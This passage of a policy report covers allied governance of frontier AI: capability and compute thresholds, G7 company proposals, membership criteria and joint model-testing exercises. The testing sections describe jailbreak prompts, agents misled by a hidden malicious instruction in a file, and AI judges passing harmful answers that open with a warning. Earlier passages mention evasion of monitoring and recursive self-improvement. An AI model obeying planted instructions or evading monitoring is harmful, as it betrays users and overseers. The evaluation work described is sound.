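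For biological risk, testers could measure how much a model helps a novice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without access to the model. If 10 of 100 novices succeeded without the model and 35 of 100 succeeded with it, the success rate would be 25 percentage points higher with the model. If members had set the threshold at a rise of 20 points, the model would seem to have crossed it.

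However, with groups of that size the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true rise could be from 14 to 36 points. Members would have to agree beforehand whether to judge a model by the best estimate or the highest plausible one. Developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger were, in effect, using the highest plausible estimate. This is the safer rule for biological weapons, though it will sometimes delay a harmless model. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, notes that every "if-then" policy like this relies on accurate evaluations.

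The question of who declares that a threshold has been crossed came up in November 2026. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, had examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

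No allied government could have reached that conclusion from the published report, because Anthropic had redacted much of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. His argument has force, but it lets the company decide how much everyone else learns about its own threshold. Allied governments could reduce the problem by letting any member's testing institute call a consultation on reasonable suspicion, but they would want stronger proof before anyone halted a release.

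Governments have suggested little beyond a meeting once a developer crosses a threshold, while some company leaders want more. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) describes proposals from leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would let regulators stop training or release above certain thresholds if safety assurances were missing, even if nobody had identified an immediate threat. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build further capabilities. He wants these rules in law because he believes a single company could break a voluntary pledge. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want proof that safeguards are in place before a developer crosses the next threshold.

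### Why a compute threshold ages badly

Legislators have often treated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for the model's abilities. EU law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to design a test.

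Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A government that examined only models above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of the models a leading developer released that year.

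A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated mainly because algorithms improve. If an ability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the same ability will take C/g^t operations after t years. If g is 3, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A model with that ability will be as dangerous as before but fall well below the threshold. Members could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to estimate g from work that developers keep secret, and the lower threshold would cover more models that are inefficient and pose no danger.

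The shift towards post-training adds to the problem. Pre-training once made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but regulators often omit newer sources of capability from their compute counts, such as distillation, model-generated training data and reasoning training.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for shared safety standards based on a different measure, pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text. OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. Kaplan welcomed the data but doubts that loss can serve as a limit on its own, since later training can add much ability without changing it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and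 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A limit barring models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The two companies measure loss on different data, so a common limit would also need a common test set. Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. This combination is harder to administer than a single number, but much closer to what governments want to know. Governments could still use compute to help decide which models to test first.

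### Three hard cases

A model that finds software flaws can be used both to repair systems and to break into them. Members should judge the danger by whether attackers can exploit the flaws faster than defenders can repair systems that many countries share. Treating the ability itself as the danger would keep a useful tool from hospitals that need it. A flaw in one online shop would not meet this test, since the shop's engineers may fix it the same day. A weakness in common encryption would meet it, because banks and ministries need years to replace the encryption, and replacing it does not stop a spy from reading files already copied. Portfolio reports that the US National Security Agency believes AI developers' discoveries already endanger some encryption in current use.

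Financial supervisors are better placed than an AI testing institute to deal with market crashes caused by AI, because they can halt trading and lend to banks. Financial markets got attention at Evian because AI-driven selling could spread between exchanges in seconds. In May 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down sharply within minutes, before they recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. But the danger comes from how banks use AI. Many banks relying on the same mediocre model could cause a crash if it led them all to sell at once, and that model would fall below any capability threshold. If a frontier model broke into a bank, however, that would be a cyber attack and belong in the arrangement.

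AI that speeds up AI research is an indirect risk because it leaves governments and testers less time to prepare for every other danger. It may also lead to recursive self-improvement, in which models design their successors without human input. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Automated research also benefits safety work, which in one week of July took 12% of the research compute directed by the company's AI agents, compared with 6% of its research compute overall.

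The arrangement should cover the use of AI to automate AI development, since a resulting loss of control could be irreversible. This risk needs its own threshold because the acceleration happens inside companies, and a test just before release would come too late. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's expert panel has recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state be able to limit the practice. Allies could adopt the disclosure rule well before they agree on any limit.

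### Benefits and risks in one arrangement

Allies might share benefits such as use of the strongest models, computing power, technical training and the results of AI research in medicine and science. The leaders behind the September call wanted to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They asked for access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, which would help countries more with checking models than with using them. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, goes further in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, calling fair access to computing power and data essential.

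Supporters of an arrangement that covers both risks and benefits can argue first that it would attract more members. A country without a leading AI company gains little from joining a group that only imposes reporting duties. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%, and governments there have good reason to ask what they would gain. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long combined benefits with oversight, helping members with nuclear medicine and power as well as inspecting their nuclear material.

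The same access can also serve both to test for risks and to provide benefits. Suppose Japan's institute gets secure access to an American model to test whether the model could break into a power grid. The institute could then use the model to find and repair flaws in Japan's own grid, with the same vetted staff and legal agreement. If risks and benefits were covered by separate arrangements, Japan would have to negotiate for that access twice.

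Critics fear that commercial aims would crowd out safety, much as jobs and energy did at the 2025 Paris summit. Ministers can publicise a new data centre more easily than an attack that was prevented. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion had weakened regulation.

Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. A national institute testing a model would face more of this pressure if its own ministers were negotiating for early use of that model, because a damning result could lose the country its early access.

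The objection is strong against giving both jobs to the same officials, but much weaker against covering both in one agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate departments for inspections and technical help. A joint allied institution could also separate the two jobs, and give its testers a budget that no trade ministry controls. A dialogue has no staff to separate, so governments that want only to talk would do better to discuss the gravest risks apart from trade and investment.

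## Who counts as an ally and who leads

Governments that agree on which dangers to handle still have to decide whom to invite. At Evian, President Macron wanted a platform for democracies, while the leaders discussed access to American models for "trusted partners". OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* recommends sharing evaluations among "democracies and like-minded nations". These labels cover different states. The United Arab Emirates may be a trusted partner but is not a democracy, and India is a democracy that stays out of military alliances.

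### Four criteria for membership

Four criteria lie behind the labels, and each protects a group from a different failure:

- Security alliance: The state has promised to defend other members, and they it. This guards against leaks, because allies usually have vetted officials and rules for handling one another's secrets.
- Democratic government: Voters can remove their leaders and courts can restrain them. This guards against a member that would use shared AI to watch and silence its own people.
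- Possession: The state has something the group needs, such as a developer, chip machinery, electricity or skilled testers. This guards against a group with good rules and no means of applying them.
- Willingness to keep the rules: The state will follow them even when they hurt its own companies. This guards against cheating.

A state that meets one criterion may well fail another. Türkiye has been in NATO since 1952, but it bought a Russian air-defence system, and in 2019 the United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme because it feared Russia would learn the aircraft's secrets. Taiwan holds free elections and is home to the chipmaker TSMC, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. That affects its place in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Taiwan endorsed the initiative's principles in a separate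 statement, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

A state can also lose the industrial capacity that qualified it as an ally. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* warns that if allied manufacturers do not modernise, the United States will rebuild their capacity at home. Chatham House calls it an open question which companies will hold the positions of TSMC and ASML in the 2030s. A group that admits a state because of its factories should therefore expect to review that decision.

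The "trusted partners" formula does not specify which of the criteria applies. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, states or companies would get access if they belonged to a defined circle of trust and accepted conditions that suited the United States. In practice, they would need American approval, which a president can withdraw.

### The Emirates, India, Singapore and Albania

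Albania serves here as the NATO member with no AI industry to speak of.

| State | Mutual-defence treaty with the US | Democratic government | Something the group needs | Willingness to keep rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No, but a close military partner | No | Money, power and data-centre sites | Signed the September call and the San Francisco Declaration |
| India | No | Yes | Engineers and a huge market | Signed the San Francisco Declaration, not the September call |
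| Singapore | No, but a close military partner | Partly: one party has always governed | Skilled testers and data centres | Signed both, and prosecutes offenders |
| Albania | Yes, through NATO | Yes | Little except experience of attack | Probably willing, with few means |

A strict democracy test would exclude the United Arab Emirates, but frontier AI models could still run there. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) shows a model of the Stargate data centre, then under construction in Abu Dhabi. If American companies run frontier models there, allies will want rules about who can enter the building, whoever governs the country. The United States already seems to give military help more weight than elections. It relaxed its limits on AI chips for the Emirates after they gave support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review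 Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026).

India passes the democracy test and has more at stake than most countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the country had over 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, as Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) records. At Evian, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that democracies need access to AI models to protect critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026). India also buys Russian weapons, so an American official might hesitate to send it a secret finding about a power grid. But a coalition that left out the largest democracy would find it hard to justify calling itself a coalition of democracies.

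Singapore does poorly on the two formal criteria but would still be one of the easiest members to work with. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The case showed that smugglers might be using Singapore and that the state was prepared to prosecute them.

Albania, by contrast, meets the criteria of alliance and democracy, which politicians like to cite, but could add almost nothing to a testing programme. However, a cyber attack in 2022 shut down many of its government services, and Albania blamed Iran and broke off relations. It needs quick warnings far more than a vote on test methods.

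The four cases suggest that members should choose the criterion to fit the task. When deciding who may see secret findings, they should look at a state's security ties and how it handles classified material. A state that hosts a large data centre should convince them that it follows rules. Democratic government matters most where a member could use a shared tool against its own citizens. An arrangement with a single membership list would have to apply either the strictest or the loosest criterion to every task.

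### What the companies proposed

Much of the debate in 2026 was about plans drafted by AI companies rather than governments. OpenAI's position changed several times. In July 2024, Altman described a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*. By February 2026, he expected that the world "may need something like an IAEA" for AI, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported.

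OpenAI went further in May 2026, as President Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi Jinping. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said it would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. He again pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and said governments could build the body by linking CAISI with AI safety institutes elsewhere, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. CAISI fits that model poorly, since the agency has inspectors and CAISI began with voluntary tests. It was also unclear whether the Trump administration would accept China's participation.

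In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took the opposite view of membership in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also align their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, speed up one another's approval of new medicines, and defend each other against AI-enabled attack. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Every state would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no delegated power.

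Amodei would start the coalition with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit less aligned states that met its standards. He wants members to keep making it more attractive to join and less attractive to stay out until, ideally, every country has joined.

Jordan Ryan replied within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), an essay for the Toda Peace Institute. He welcomes Amodei's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, but thinks the international half of the plan fails on verification and legitimacy. He argues that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, not only where governments already trust each other, and that states that must obey the rules should help write them. He notes that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but leaves out the nuclear institutions, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He also objects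 that Amodei treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although their weak hospitals and cyber defences leave them among the most exposed.

Ryan also acknowledges that inspection is hard in exactly the areas at issue. In 2001, after a decade of work on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States rejected the draft. Ryan's response is to start early. He wants a UN General Assembly process on verification, a central role for the most exposed states in setting testing and reporting standards, and designs drawn from arms control that can work between rivals. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

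Ryan's complaints about verification and legitimacy differ in strength. The fact that a virus made with AI would cross every border does not mean that every state must help govern AI. If all the frontier developers were inside the coalition and obeyed its rules, states outside it would be safer too, even without a vote. Chinese developers would be outside, however, so the verification complaint is largely about China. The legitimacy complaint covers the other hundred-odd states, and Amodei has no good answer to it beyond promising to admit them later. But a UN body can certify only the models that developers' home governments let it examine, and Ryan does not explain why the United States would agree to that.

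### The lunch at Evian and after

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders and eleven AI executives talked for more than two hours at Evian, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Leaders of India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in the summit as partners. Altman, who spoke first among the executives, told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and asked for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks.

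Amodei and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, asked for a coalition led by the United States. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) attributes this to two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC. According to The Indian Express, Amodei's terms included structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and components that excluded China, and cooperation on cyber attack, bioterrorism and intelligence. Hassabis wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies, as quoted in Tom Wheeler's *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026).

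Canada's Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, and compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. An OpenAI official gave this account to reporters, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), and the company wanted Carney's support. The Financial Stability Board cannot give its members orders, so Carney may have been offering Washington little more than the chair of a committee.

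The lunch produced no binding agreement, but Macron promised a platform for democracies to define standards. A ministerial meeting was planned for September to shape the platform.

Altman set out his plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He now wanted the United States to lead the forum, and the forum to make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This changed his proposal from a discussion forum to a club, a group that gives its members a benefit it can deny to others. He also wanted the forum to govern the laboratories and curb the commercial pressure to race. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identifies enforcement as the weak spot. Outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model, whereas inspectors can walk round an aircraft or an enrichment plant.

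On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements and conceded that the United States must set credible standards at home if it is to lead abroad (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). The company also called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

The company's proposal of 21 September was its most detailed and its most cautious. OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models. The work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies, and build on institutes in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the UK. Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) describes three subjects for the standards:

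- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI does on its own inside a company;
- how humans keep oversight, including which automated research should trigger immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

The standards would not be licences, and governments would not have to review or approve models before release. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. China is missing from the list of institutes, although OpenAI said the standards should favour no country and the proposal came out in the week Xi visited the White House. In May, OpenAI had used a body with inspectors as its model. The September proposal is far more detailed but drops almost all of that body's powers.

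### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in September, according to Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Investors dislike a business that one government order can close to foreigners, so both companies gain from any arrangement that makes foreign access predictable.

OpenAI's Lehane told reporters at Evian that he hoped common standards would help ensure continued access to frontier models. A single standard would also save the company from meeting a different one in every market. OpenAI has the same aim in the United States, where its *Public policy agenda* supports overriding state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. An international standard without licences or required reviews would not delay a release unless a government made it law.

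Anthropic had a more urgent reason. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company had to suspend its newest models for every customer, including Americans, to comply with the US order of June. Structured access for allies would restore its sales in their countries. Denying chips to China would also hold back competitors whose cheap models Anthropic's customers could otherwise use. Amodei's mandatory tests would let a government block Anthropic's models as well as anyone else's, but a large company that already tests heavily can comply more easily than a new rival.

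Google has not published a comparable plan, so its interest can only be inferred. It sells AI and cloud services in most allied countries and would save money if they all accepted one set of tests. It would also benefit from American leadership because it knows how to lobby the government that would set the rules.

Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, warned against this at Evian. He told Politico that owning and enforcing the standards is a way to become "unassailable" in other countries. Mensch has a commercial interest in saying so, since he sells AI that Europeans can control, but he is right that control of the standards needs watching. Standards are open to any developer if they require evidence of safety rather than a particular American test run on American computers. Wheeler proposes including governments and civil society in the drafting and making the resulting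 standards enforceable.

### Three models of leadership

The case for an American lead starts with resources that only the United States has. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing. The United States also has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with about 15% for China, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. No other government can directly compel the strongest developers.

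But a government with that much power has little need to bind itself. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that the United States opposes multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage. Macron called the American order in June "strictly nationalist". An American lead would give allies real protection only if the United States accepted some limit on its freedom to act, such as a duty to consult allies before cutting them off.

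Advocates of middle-power leadership start from that doubt. At Davos in January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to avoid being forced to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (quoted in Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026, *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI*). In *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity*, Emerson (2026) argues that the United States, China and Russia are all failing the world, and that the EU would have to play a major part in any coalition. In early June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

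In the same week as the Evian lunch, officials and researchers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some of them wanted AI companies to answer to an authority separate from both the United States and China. One speaker said that staff at leading American laboratories did not consider the US government a reliable partner, so they wanted middle powers to step in. This claim is anonymous hearsay, though the June order makes it believable. Another speaker admitted that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the chips.

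Money is the hardest obstacle for middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports nearly $286 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, and projects that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. It concludes that middle powers cannot match this spending and should concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, likewise prefers partnerships built on complementary strengths to a hopeless pursuit of independence. Leicht's *The Moonshot* sketches a joint frontier model, but says readers can take the sketch as either a plan or proof that the idea would never work.

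In the boldest version, middle powers would restrain the superpowers. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement under which they would jointly deter anyone, the United States included, from building AI far beyond human ability. It argues that a country without such AI would depend on the goodwill of the superpower that had it and on that superpower's ability to control it. The motive is sound, but deterrence requires a threat of serious harm, and these countries may struggle to make one against the United States because most rely on its technology and some on its protection.

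Middle powers are more convincing when they set the agenda, as they have been doing. Norway and Finland launched the September call, and France convened the Paris meeting. These governments can develop test methods, agree on incident categories and write the drafts that Washington later amends. Most of them also want to keep US participation possible. The G7 Research Group observed both impulses at Evian, where the other members discussed a US-led coalition while bringing their national AI champions to the talks.

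In a third model, a few trusted states agree on rules first and admit others later, as in Amodei's coalition or Macron's platform. This model is possible with or without American leadership, and most proposals for an allied arrangement assume it.

### The argument for starting small

Supporters of a small allied group argue that frontier developers are based in only a few states, that small groups agree faster, that members who trust each other can share secrets, and that other states will follow once the group works. If all of this is true, there is little point in waiting for every state to agree.

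The concentration of developers is an argument for a small group, but that group may be the United States and China rather than a set of allies. The United States has 75% of large-scale computing power and China has 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other states together. A group of allies without the United States would therefore oversee very little, and one with the United States would still miss China. Supporters of an allied group can reply that governing AI takes more than computers. The Netherlands and Taiwan hold parts of the supply chain, Britain has skilled testers, and many allies run the banks and power grids that an attacker would target. That justifies inviting them, but a rule about what developers may do still needs the American government's support.

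Simple arithmetic supports the claim about speed. Suppose every member must consent to a text, and each independently has a 95% chance of accepting it. All seven members of a small group would accept it about 70% of the time, all 24 members of a larger one about 29% of the time, and all 193 UN members almost never. But real governments do not object at random. The two notable countries that did not sign the 2025 Paris statement, the United States and Britain, are among the world's closest allies. Pax Silica, by contrast, had 24 signatories about six months after its launch, including Kazakhstan, because its declaration is not binding. How much a text demands seems to matter more than how many governments must agree to it. A small group does have the advantage that it can go ahead without a reluctant member, unless that member is the United States.

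Trust between allies is less dependable than the argument assumes. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. The June order on Anthropic's models likewise made no exception for the countries the United States trusts with its most sensitive intelligence. Allies also compete commercially, and a finding about a model's weaknesses could help a rival firm. But the United States resumed sharing nuclear secrets with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. Trust helped, but Britain also had something to offer in return, and a middle power with excellent testers might earn access in the same way.

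If allies set AI rules first, other countries may still follow a different group. Supporters of starting with allies can cite the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. More than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. But as Wheeler's Brookings article points out, the task force could blacklist those that did not comply, so fear of blacklisting had much to do with its success. In AI, states that resent the allied rules can join another group. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, five more than had joined Pax Silica.

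The founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency is a better precedent for supporters and partly addresses Ryan's complaint. Eight states, all on friendly terms with the United States, began drafting its statute in the mid-1950s. In 1956 they brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, and the enlarged group revised the draft before 81 countries met to approve it. Starting with a small group made the early drafting faster, and the newcomers still had a say in the rules. An allied group on AI could do the same by setting a date, before its standards become final, for India, Kenya or Brazil to propose changes.

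## Testing models in common

Few of the states that join an allied arrangement can test every new model themselves. A Japanese official who wants to know whether a model can break into a power grid may have only a British test to rely on, and must then decide whether Japan should accept the result.

### Four degrees of cooperation

Testing institutes can work together more or less closely:

- Exchanging methods: Institutes tell each other how they test and perhaps share code, but each chooses its own models and keeps its own results.
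- Running the same test: Two or more institutes give the same tasks to the same model and compare the scores.
- Pooling results: They treat their separate runs as one body of evidence, so that London's runs count towards Tokyo's estimate.
- Mutual recognition: One state accepts another's test or certificate as if it were its own, and does not repeat it.

Allies can accept each other's test results and still make their own decisions. The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each decides for itself which medicines to approve. Similarly, Japan could accept a British finding that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks but disagree with Britain about whether the model is safe to release.

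Allied institutes now routinely exchange methods, and in three published exercises they have run the same tests and pooled the results. But the public repository promised in Paris does not exist yet. No publication from their network commits a member to accept another member's test in place of its own.

### NAAIMES and the missing word

Most of this work goes through NAAIMES. According to *Safer together*, governments agreed on the idea in Seoul in May 2024, with the mission of promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

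In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and dropped "safety institutes" from its name. Hersey and Yoo (2025) saw a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus". In the official announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members said the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said progress depended on trust. Britain also became Network Coordinator. In that role it can shape the agenda and lead the drafting of guidance, but it cannot give orders to other members.

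The announcement does not mention American pressure, though the timing suggests some. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) reported that Vice President Vance said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names that year. The US institute's industry consortium did the same in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

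Those who defend such changes think the work matters more than the label. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* reports that when Britain renamed its institute, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said the title might change but the work had to go on. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* also treats the name as a distraction, provided that institutes study faults in AI systems as well as misuse. It compares worrying only about misuse to checking who the pilot is and ignoring the aeroplane. The American consortium lends this view some support, as it has a task group on chemical and biological security under its new name. A neutral word may also make it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

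Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Security*, however, argues that an institution's name reflects its purpose. It reads the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. The same worry applies to the network. Outsiders could criticise a network of safety institutes for neglecting a dangerous ability, but a network for measurement could fulfil its purpose even if it spent years studying customer-service software.

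The new name probably changed little about the members' joint tests, which were about method from the start. But it removed a standard to which outsiders could hold the members. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the role of CAISI, the US member, as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

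### Three joint exercises

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Up to 14 | Three public tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual ability |
| Second, early 2025: multilingual safety | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language |
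| Third, July 2025: fraud and data leakage | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | One larger closed model, one smaller open one | 9 | 156 per language |
| Third, July 2025: hacking | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two open models | Not compared | 119 puzzles, 10 attempts each |

Current models are far stronger than these, so the scores have aged. The reasons why the testers disagreed have not.

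In the pilot, experts from the three institutes met weekly and ran the same tests on Meta's Llama model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on school mathematics, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to their own software, which extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

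The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for the reading comprehension test. The American team had the model reason step by step and tuned its instructions to the test, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The other two teams used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 in Singapore, where the team also supplied four worked examples, and 73.3 in Britain, where the team supplied none. Nobody had made a mistake, but a reader who saw only the British score would have underestimated the model by almost ten points. Only the American team ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, though the worked examples were all in English.

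*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the members tested two models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and the models performed worst on jailbreaks.

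A third AI model graded the same answers to test whether an "AI judge" could replace human reviewers. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. They disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it. National context also complicated the testing. Canada's reviewers translated prompts for Hong Kong but assessed the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested misuse.

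The same exercise had a cybersecurity part, with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a job. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, names Mistral Large as the model tested.

The third exercise, which the members published for a meeting in Vancouver, tested only agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both halves of the exercise. In the half on fraud and data leakage, some requests were plainly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was so vague that an agent might mistakenly post a password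 or write to the wrong person.

The larger model passed 46% of these tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail not only by behaving dangerously but also by refusing a harmless request or, on the vague tasks, by being unable to work the tools. One AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. For instance, when an agent began a harmful job and then paused to ask a question, human reviewers failed it but some AI judges passed it. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, including over whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the name.

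For the hacking half, Britain, the EU and Australia used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an agent must find a hidden string of text by breaking or decoding something. They agreed on a basic set-up, then varied one setting at a time and combined all the runs in a single statistical analysis. This is the closest the network has come to pooling results. One of the two puzzle sets was a version that CAISI had built, although CAISI did not take part.

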